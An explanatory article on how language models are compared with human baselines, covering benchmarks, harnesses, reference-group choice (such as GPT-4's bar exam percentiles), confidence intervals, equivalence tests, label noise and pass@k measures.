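# Comparing language models with people: how it is measured, and why yes-or-no verdicts on AI intelligence fail

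## What a comparison between a model and people consists of

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers and outside researchers test these programs on questions and tasks, and often report a human score beside the model's. Claims that a model is "at human level" or "superhuman" are based on these comparisons. People who say a model is "not really intelligent" usually point to a task where people succeed and the model fails.

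The methods for comparing models with people come from machine learning and psychology. Machine learning contributes the test format, a fixed list of items that software can score, and psychology contributes older tools for drawing conclusions about a person's ability from their answers. Consistent ways of testing AI were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency.

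### How a language model takes a test

A test question reaches the model as a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, reports in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero. One cause is how providers' computers batch requests. The network recommends asking each question several times.

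A harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the software that runs and grades the test, and points out that a test of an "agent" measures the model and its harness together. The harness can greatly affect the score. In July 2026 OpenAI tripled the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material to make room for new. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

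A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). That title is half right, because the 62.7% also came from a harness, and a model cannot play at all without one. ARC Prize's harness lets the model carry notes forward as it plays.

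A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have chosen, so two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who concludes from a score that a model is good at graduate-level science is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

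Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, undermines that conclusion because the model may reproduce an answer from that data. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of BART, an early language model, on a set of factual questions called WebQuestions. BART got 76% right when the questions or answers also appeared in its training examples, and under 2% when neither did. Testers usually guard against contamination by keeping test material secret. In July 2026, NIST began a testing program that runs models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Publishers of IQ tests have long kept their questions secret too.

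### From answers to a statement about ability

Nobody can observe verbal ability directly, but a test score is evidence about it. Psychologists call the ability that a test's makers want to measure a construct, to distinguish it from the score. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, a US professional body for educational testing, defines ability in one branch of test theory as a theoretical value for the test taker's level on the trait.

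A raw score is hard to interpret by itself. Twenty points on a vocabulary test might be excellent or dismal. The publisher therefore gives the test to a large sample of the people it is intended for, called the norm sample, and compares each later test taker's score with that sample's results. A percentile is the simplest way to express the comparison. Someone at the 84th percentile scored higher than about 84% of the norm sample. IQ expresses the same information on another scale. The publisher sets the norm sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, at 15. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Subtracting 100 from an IQ and dividing by 15 gives a number that a table of the normal distribution converts to a percentile.

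For example, in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the WPPSI-III, an IQ test for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet 4 was a database of everyday facts collected from web users, in the form "a fawn is a deer", with a mathematical method for ranking possible answers. The example is historical, and ConceptNet was not a language model.

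ConceptNet earned 20 raw points for Information (everyday facts), 3 for Word Reasoning (guessing a thing from clues) and 20 for Vocabulary. The publisher's tables convert raw points into scaled scores with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In the tables for children aged exactly four, ConceptNet's scaled scores were 10, 7 and 13. Its Word Reasoning score was therefore one standard deviation below average, (7 − 10) / 3 = −1, which is the 16th percentile. The three scaled scores add up to 30, which the publisher's table converts to a verbal IQ of 100, the 50th percentile.

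Psychologists score a child's IQ test against norms for the child's age. ConceptNet had no age, so Ohlsson and colleagues tried the norms for several ages. ConceptNet looked average against four-year-olds, but the same answers gave it a verbal IQ of 88 (the 21st percentile) against five-year-olds and 72 (roughly the 3rd percentile) against seven-year-olds.

Ohlsson and colleagues denied that their result showed ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, and its wrong answers support them. The real test items are confidential, so the researchers made up their own examples. When asked why people put on sunscreen in summer, ConceptNet returned "used for box". When given three clues to "lion", including that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, it ranked "dog" first and "farm" second. A child who scores 100 rarely fails like that. The norms can be used to infer ability from a score only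 if the test measures the same thing in the new test taker as in the norm sample. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance.

The label "IQ" means very little without a norm sample. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, built their own scale from a weighted sum of 15 subtests. Google's search engine scored an "absolute IQ" of 47.28 on it in 2016, and six-year-olds scored 55.5. On a normed test, the average six-year-old has an IQ of 100 because the publisher sets the scale that way. The 47.28 is a sum of points, so it doesn't show where Google would rank among people.

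### The six parts of a comparison

A complete comparison, such as the one in the 2015 study, specifies the system, the harness it runs in, the test, the scoring measure, the group of people it is compared with, and the conditions under which they were tested.

| Part | What it fixes | In the 2015 study |
|---|---|---|
| S | The system and its version | ConceptNet 4, release of March 2012 |
| H | The harness | Under 500 lines of Python that turned questions into database queries |
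| T | The test | Three verbal subtests of the WPPSI-III |
| M | The measure | Verbal IQ, from the top-ranked answer to each item |
| G | The group of people | Four-year-olds in the norm sample |
| C | The conditions for those people | Open questions, one child alone with a psychologist |

Each part can affect the result. Changing G took ConceptNet from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. For T, an examiner may choose among five verbal subtests, and ConceptNet scored between the 21st and the 79th percentile of four-year-olds depending on the choice. For M, the researchers also tried a lenient rule that credited the best of the five top-ranked answers. Most subtest scores barely changed, but the scaled score on Similarities ("pen and pencil are both ...") rose from 13 to 19, or from the 84th percentile to above the 99th. For S, an earlier release of ConceptNet scored 19 on the same subtest under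 the strict rule. For H, ConceptNet answered "blue" to nearly every question about colour, including the colour of snow, until the researchers wrote a special routine.

The claim "AI is at human level" can't be checked because it doesn't fill in this form. It mentions AI and humans without specifying the system S or the group G, and it omits H, T, M and C. Judged by ConceptNet's answers, for example, it would be true if "human" meant four-year-olds and false if it meant seven-year-olds.

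More careful claims have gaps too. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize announced that it "surpasses human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels", in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. This claim specifies S and T. The post gives scores of 63% and 99% for two harnesses but does not link the 96% to either, so H is unspecified. M is only partly specified, because the post counts levels but does not explain whether surpassing someone on a level means, for example, finishing it at all or finishing it in fewer moves. G is just "human", and C is missing. The post is a few lines long and links to a fuller analysis, but people repeat the short claim.

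### The leaderboards of 2019 to 2021

When IBM's Deep Blue won at chess, its human opponent was the champion, Garry Kasparov. Language understanding had no champion to test systems against, and Declerck and colleagues complain that researchers often estimated the "human baseline", the human score on the same test, naively or vaguely. The resulting claims of superhuman performance concern systems that are now obsolete, most of which needed separate training for each task. These claims are still useful examples because the published record is detailed enough to fill in most of the six parts.

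GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averaged scores on nine English tasks. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a human baseline of 87.1, which it calls a conservative estimate. The baseline came from crowdworkers without special expertise, who were given brief instructions and 20 examples per task. The best system scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and another had reached 88.4 by early July, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which specifies that systems had passed "non-expert humans". The systems also had far more examples to learn from than the crowdworkers did, including 393,000 for one of the nine tasks.

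Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks chosen to be within reach of most college-educated English speakers. People averaged 89.8 on it. By 29 December 2020 a single DeBERTa model from Microsoft had scored 89.9, and by 6 January 2021 an ensemble of DeBERTa models led the ranking with 90.3. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) called this a milestone toward general AI, but added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a higher average does not imply a higher score on every task.

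In He and colleagues' results, the ensemble had a higher average score than people, but it beat them on only three tasks and lost on five. Its lead came from one reading-comprehension task, MultiRC, where it averaged 76.0 over two measures and people averaged 66.9. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and the ensemble 92.3. MultiRC also has a doubtful answer key. Declerck and colleagues found an item about what changes an object's motion in which "mass of the object" is marked true and "the object's mass" is marked false, so a careful reader who gives both the same answer loses points.

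*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) criticises the way SuperGLUE scores are averaged. It uses a geometric mean, which is pulled down sharply by a very low score on any one task, and this puts people back ahead of DeBERTa, by 88.7 to 87.6. But those figures also include two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out, and DeBERTa did poorly on both. Over the eight official tasks alone, the geometric mean still favours DeBERTa, by 89.9 to 89.1, so people regained the lead because of the added sets more than the change of mean.

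The broadest criticism, from Declerck and colleagues in 2023, mostly concerns G and C. On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, people and systems did not answer the same questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score rests on 100 items, 3% of the test set, and DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 points amounts to one or two of those questions. Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for MultiRC nobody disclosed it. The method of calculating the human score also varied. Usually it was the majority vote of several workers, but on one task it was an average of individuals. In SQuAD, a separate reading test, one worker's answer counted as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the truth, so any disagreement among them lowered the human score.

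A majority vote raises the human score, while low pay and a bad answer key lower it. Declerck and colleagues therefore concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite without better experiments. They asked benchmark makers to report how many people they had hired and those people's background, pay and training, and to release the individual answers so that others could recompute the baseline. Audits of human baselines have since checked how often researchers do this.

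## Which people: the choice of reference group

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) carried out one of these audits in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then turned it into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how models and people differ. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) summarise the faults in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei co-wrote: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

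*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. Developers should also report the human scores, the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgment.

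*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that a "surprising number" of tests of human-like performance have no human data, only an answer key. In the paper's study of several common benchmarks, people often disagreed with the key. Agreement was high on only one benchmark, a set of simple ethical questions, where it was 88%.

Good documentation tells readers who took the test. It doesn't settle who should have taken it, and "human" can mean very different people.

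### What "human" can mean

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested several groups on the same task. People and models read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to several people, to anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. The comparison used 174 comments, and each of the 73 people judged 48 of them.

| Who | Accuracy |
|---|---|
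| Crowdworkers who reported expertise in English | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who reported none | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-reported experts | 86.2% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Best individual | 95.7% |

A model that scored 75% here would be above the crowdworkers but below the students, and one that scored 83% would be above the students but below the vote.

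Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, are a popular reference group because they are cheap and quick to hire, but the crowdworkers in a study are not a representative sample of adults. Hartmann admitted only women aged 20 to 27, reasoning that they were most likely to do well at the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that, for six of the SuperGLUE tasks, the benchmark's makers kept only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round.

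Human scores also depend on training. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) gives several human scores for one benchmark, all from undergraduates in English programmes. Before training, a majority vote of five students got 81% right on 20 items. After training, the students averaged 90.2% on 100 items, or 92.5% without the one who failed the follow-up test. Their first answers during the main work matched the final key 96.7% of the time, but this overstates their accuracy because the key was made by checking and revising those same answers.

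To find out how the average adult performs, a tester needs a representative sample, one that resembles the population in age, education and so on. Romero and colleagues note that AI researchers more often use graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

People who take an exam are another convenient group, because the examiners have already tested thousands or millions of them. They have usually studied for the exam and have a reason to try hard. They are also self-selected, and the mix of people can change from one exam date to the next.

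A tester who compares a model with specialists has to verify that they are trained in the subject. In Hartmann's study, self-reported expertise made no difference. The recruitment platform's category was "English language", which many people probably didn't read as linguistics. The students did about 12 points better even though English was their second language, but there were only seven of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

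The best individual is the standard in chess, as it was when IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Champions like these have proved themselves over many games, whereas the top scorer in a single test may owe part of the lead to luck. Hartmann's best annotator made only about two mistakes, but on fewer than 50 comments. That person does seem to have been very good, and the best model scored only 89.9% on the same comments.

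Finally, "human" can mean a team. The crudest team is a majority vote among people who don't confer. Suppose each voter gets a yes-or-no question right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority of three voters is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the majority of eleven with probability about 0.92, although no individual has become better at the task. The gain shrinks when people make the same mistakes, as they did in Hartmann's study. For example, many annotators treated "everyone" as generic, although the instructions classed it as plural.

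### How the group changes the result

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. Specialists with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, slightly better than the outsiders and much worse than the specialists.

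Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders answered wrongly. Because those specialists would score 100% on Diamond by construction, a fair baseline needs new people. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and reported that its model o1 beat them, scoring 77.3% on a single try. Romero and colleagues put specialists' accuracy at about 70%.

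OpenAI added that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects". Its results by subject support that caution, since o1 scored 92.8% in physics but only 64.7% in chemistry. The table has no human scores by subject, so it doesn't show whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. The question is now mostly historical, because the top score was 95.45% in September 2026, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

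BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, has two human standards, the average rater and the best rater, and people who cite it don't always specify which they mean. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 performed similarly to or better than "the human" on 17 of the 23 tasks in a harder subset. This is a far stronger claim if "the human" is the best rater rather than the average one.

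The choice of reference group also affects results in competitions. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a website anyone can join, it did better than 93% of competitors. At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school students, it placed at the 49th percentile. The problems and rules also differed, so the difference in competitors explains only part of the gap.

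#### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam result is a cleaner example, because the score stayed the same and only the comparison group changed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The body that designs the exam doesn't publish the distribution of scores, so the researchers behind the result looked up GPT-4's score in figures from Illinois for February 2019, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

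Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Reuters gives recent Illinois pass rates of 68% for July and 43% for February. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, compared GPT-4's reported score of 298 with the scores of other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
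| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, about 62% of first-timers score below 298, GPT-4's score, and about 30% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who pass, (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 46%, score below GPT-4. Martínez gives both 45% and 48% for this figure.

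Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the original researchers, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about the February exam, when most test takers had already failed once.

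The essay scores are also less reliable than the rest. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, but he noted that the people who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and reported no training as bar examiners. A different essay score would change GPT-4's standing in every row.

Which percentile to use depends on the question. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argues that first-time test takers are the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. February's group of test takers does not seem right for any question.

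#### The Brazilian entrance exam

A very large reference group doesn't guarantee a good baseline. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, including the national exam, ENEM. On the 2024 ENEM, all twenty beat the human baseline in languages, humanities and natural sciences, and the weakest model fell short only in mathematics. Godoy writes that the exam evaluated more than four million students, but according to the news site Brasil de Fato, 4,325,960 people registered and 73.5% of them, or about 3.2 million, turned up.

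Godoy took the human baseline from *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), not from those people. That paper used the 2022 exam and appeared in August 2024, before the 2024 exam took place. The models and the students therefore answered questions from different years, and the models weren't given the questions that needed a picture.

Godoy also doesn't specify which students the baseline represents. Locatelli and colleagues split the students into eight groups by an index of parents' education, family wealth and learning resources at home. The score rises from 47% in the poorest group to 77% in the richest. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 87% in humanities and 58% in natural sciences, in both cases higher than every group except the richest. GPT-4 scored 23% in mathematics, below the poorest group's 27%.

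These human scores are most likely the percentages of questions on which each group's most common answer was correct, although Locatelli and colleagues call them average percentages of correct answers. The languages section had 50 questions, so an even percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions, and all eight groups have one. Eight true averages would all land on even numbers only about once in 256 tries, and the scores in the other subjects also fit whole numbers of questions. If that is how they were calculated, the scores are probably well above what a typical student in each group scored, and the models in Godoy's comparison beat a tougher standard than the average student.

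### Specialists or a cross-section of adults

Specialists are the natural reference group when the question is whether a model could take over a job. A law firm wants to know how a model compares with the lawyer who would otherwise do the work, and beating people who failed the bar exam is not a reason to use it. Hartmann recruited students for the same reason, because a linguist who needs comments labelled would normally hire a student assistant. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle, times professionals whom it hires on contract.

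But the person who would otherwise do the work isn't always a specialist. Someone with a chemistry question and no chemist to ask would search the web, so GPQA's outsiders are the better comparison in that case. A specialist baseline also covers only one field at a time, so a model that matches a physicist in physics and a lawyer in law has matched a panel of specialists, which no single person could do.

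For claims about general ability, a cross-section of the population makes more sense than a hand-picked group, which shows what some people can do after years of practice and hides how much people vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population as the reference group. They grade a question by the share *p* of all people who would answer it correctly, as L = −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The base can differ between abilities, and estimating it is part of their project.

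Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate *p*. The model gets the question, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate, and a description of the world's population. To check the method, the researchers had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made small errors. That is encouraging, but everyone in the check had taken one of the tests. We therefore can't tell from it how well the method works for people who haven't, and the extrapolation is needed because of them.

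A cross-section of adults is a weak baseline for specialised subjects, because most adults know very little about most of them. On GPQA they would presumably score close to the 25% expected from guessing, since even skilled non-experts with web access reached only 34%. Against that baseline, GPT-4's 39% would count as "above human level" in graduate science, even though it got most of the questions wrong. A specialist baseline is much more informative for such a test. A cross-section works better on tasks that nearly every adult has had a chance to learn, such as following instructions or remembering a short list.

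### Picking the group after seeing the scores

A researcher who chooses the reference group after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion too. GPT-4's bar exam score could support "better than nine in ten test takers" or "below the typical person who passed". A reader who sees only one of these claims can't tell that the same score could also support the other.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose a researcher tests five groups of people, each with a true average of 75%, and each group's measured average is typically off by about 3 points. The lowest measured average will be about 71.5% on average. A model that scores 73% is worse than all five groups, but it will usually look better than the lowest-scoring group. If the paper reports only that group, it will describe the model as better than people.

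Someone who wants people to outscore the model can do the reverse and choose a stronger group. Testers often have good reasons to remove careless participants, but the more they remove, the higher the human score gets. Hartmann excluded annotators who did worse than chance on comments that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of those who remained. The 20 people left averaged 78.5%. If the answers used to select people also count towards their score, lucky guesses both help someone get into the group and raise its average.

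The filtering favoured people, and the best model still beat the selected group by 16 points, so the filtering can't explain the model's lead. Hartmann had also written down the hypotheses in advance. One was that the best model would beat "the mean human accuracy", but Hartmann acknowledges that this phrase can be defined in several ways. Readers can judge the choice of group because the paper reports all the groups and releases the individual answers.

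It is safer to name the group before the test and to screen people on separate questions. SuperGLUE screened people in a training round that used different items from the main test. A researcher with several defensible groups can report the model's result against each.

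## What "matches" and "exceeds" mean in numbers

The simplest numerical comparison between a model and a reference group is the difference in mean accuracy, which is the model's score minus the group's average score. If the model gets 85% of the questions right and the group averages 80%, the difference is 5 percentage points.

Whether 5 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary. The standardised difference accounts for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the human scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the model scores 5 / 10 = 0.5 standard deviations above the human average. If it is 2.5 points, the model scores 2 standard deviations above. If the human scores follow a bell curve, the model does better than about 69% of people in the first case and 98% in the second.

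Human scores don't always follow a bell curve. Suppose nine people score 95% and a tenth, who misread the instructions, scores 25%. Their mean is 88%, so a model that scores 90% exceeds "average human performance" even though nine of the ten people did better. A claim that a model exceeds people could mean that it beats their average, most of them or all of them.

To find the model's percentile directly, a researcher counts how many people scored lower, which requires each person's score. Benchmark makers don't always release individual scores. ReliabilityBench, for example, has success rates from 189 people in the US and the UK but no information about individual participants, so Romero and colleagues could not divide the participants into reference groups.

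None of these statistics shows whether the model and the people get the same questions wrong. A researcher has to compare their answers item by item to find that out.

### Uncertainty about people and about questions

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with over 200 questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people without specialist knowledge. When the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%, the test's makers wrote that people outperformed every model tested.

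A different nine people would have had a different average. The standard error measures how much such averages typically vary. It equals the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If, for illustration, the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 10 / √9 = 3.3 points. For a sample of nine, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the average, so it would run from about 76% to 91%. (If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average.) Fable's 81.9% is well inside that interval, so we can't conclude from these data that Fable was worse than the average person of this kind.

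The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed standard deviation of 10 points. Fable would fall outside the interval only if the standard deviation were below about 2.3 points, which would require the nine people to have unusually similar scores.

The SimpleBench site has since been changed to show the claim that people outperform every model crossed out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle. This implies that at least one model has now reached the human score. But by the same arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model would need to score more than about 91% to be clearly ahead of the average person.

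The questions are a sample too, and the gap between Fable and people would have been somewhat different on 200 others of the same kind. If we also assume that the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points, then 200 questions give a standard error of 40 / √200 = 2.8 points. Combined with the uncertainty about people, this makes √(3.3² + 2.8²) = 4.3 points, which is more than twice the measured gap of 1.8.

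More questions can't make up for having too few people, or the reverse. A researcher can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of questions only if the claim is about accuracy on those exact questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

#### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

The difference between Fable and people on SimpleBench wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that Fable matched them, because nine people are too few to reliably detect a modest difference. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, a test with nine people would usually fail to detect that a model was truly 5 points worse than the average person. If a non-significant difference counted as a match, almost any model would match people in a study that tested very few of them.

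An equivalence test avoids this problem. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The model counts as equivalent to people only if the data rule out both a human lead and a model lead larger than that margin. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

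For Fable, that interval runs from a model lead of 4.4 points to a human lead of 8.0, counting only the uncertainty about people. With a margin of 5 points, Fable fails the equivalence test, because a human lead of 6 or 7 points is still plausible. It also fails the ordinary test for a difference, so nine people aren't enough to tell. If the averages and the spread stayed the same, about 29 people would be enough to establish equivalence within 5 points.

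### When the answer key is unreliable

Some comparisons use even fewer people. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The 26 tasks, counting each language separately, involved classifying texts, grouping them by topic, ranking search results and rating how similar two sentences are. People averaged 77.6 out of 100. Three models scored higher, and the best averaged 80.1.

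In 14 of the 26 tasks, models scored outside the 95% confidence interval for human performance, which can mean either above or below it. In Arabic sentiment classification, for example, people scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. El Assadi and colleagues found that the models were often outside the interval on tasks where the annotators disagreed with each other.

The human intervals are also less reliable than they look. For classification, HUME used a formula that treats the questions as the sample, so someone who gets 70% right on 48 questions gets an interval of roughly 56% to 81%. This accounts for the small number of questions but not the small number of annotators, who were two for English and one for each other language. All were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language processing.

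For grouping texts and ranking search results, the interval was the range of the annotators' scores. The range of two people's scores contains the median of the population they come from about half the time, far less than 95%. Some of the 14 differences might therefore disappear with more annotators.

Disagreement among annotators matters because if people can't agree on the answers, the answer key may be partly arbitrary. When labelling the emotion in a text, people scored only 45.8, and their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 49.2 when grouping scientific papers, where they agreed no better than chance, and 97.6 on a similar task about cities, where they agreed closely. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that a low human score is often a sign of a badly specified task rather than a human limitation.

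Errors in the answer key, called label noise, can make a model outscore a person who is more accurate. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A person who answers every question correctly scores 90. Suppose also that a model was trained on texts labelled by the people who wrote the key, and learned to make some of the same mistakes. It answers 85 of the 90 correctly keyed questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on 8 of the other 10. It scores 93 and "exceeds human performance", although it gave the true answer to only 87 questions and the person gave it to all 100.

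Random errors in the key alone wouldn't reverse the order. If the key were wrong on a random 10% of questions, the person would score 90 and a model with a true accuracy of 87% would score about 80. The gap would shrink from 13 points to about 10, but the person would stay ahead. The order reverses only when the mistakes in the key follow a pattern that the model has learned.

El Assadi and colleagues suspect that their embedding models did this on the ambiguous tasks. They also gave nine language models the annotators' instructions on every kind of task except grouping, and the language models scored 76.1 and people 81.2. But noise doesn't explain all the results. On English search results, the best embedding model beat people by 96.4 to 87.2, and this lead is more believable because the annotators agreed well.

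### Single tries and repeated tries

Because a model's answers vary between runs, testers also have to decide how many tries count. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single try, pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k tries. If the model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, then

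pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

With *p* = 0.7 and four tries, the chance that at least one try succeeds (pass@4) is 99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 24%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for a programmer with a reliable automatic check, who can let the model try four times and keep whatever passes. A company that lets a model answer customers without checking the answers should care much more about pass^4.

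Testers usually run more than k tries and average over all the ways to pick k of them. For example, if a model gets a question right in five of six tries, there are 15 ways to pick four tries, and in 5 of those all four answers are right. Its estimated pass^4 on that question is 5/15, or a third. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses five tries to estimate pass^3 on 17 tasks in engineering simulation. The best of six models, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%.

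#### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models.

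The main score, family pass^4, credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 right answers in total, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fit that rule. It was one of five models that answered at least 96% of prompts correctly on a single try, but its family score was 80.5%. If each prompt had counted only once, errors on 4% of prompts could have spoiled at most 16% of the families, and Carbon would have scored at least 84%.

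| Measure, for the top five models | Score |
|---|---|
| Single answers right (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Families with all 16 answers right (family pass^4) | 85.8% on average |
| The same, if 97% of answers were right and errors were independent | 61% |
| The same, if all the errors fell in a few families | 97% |

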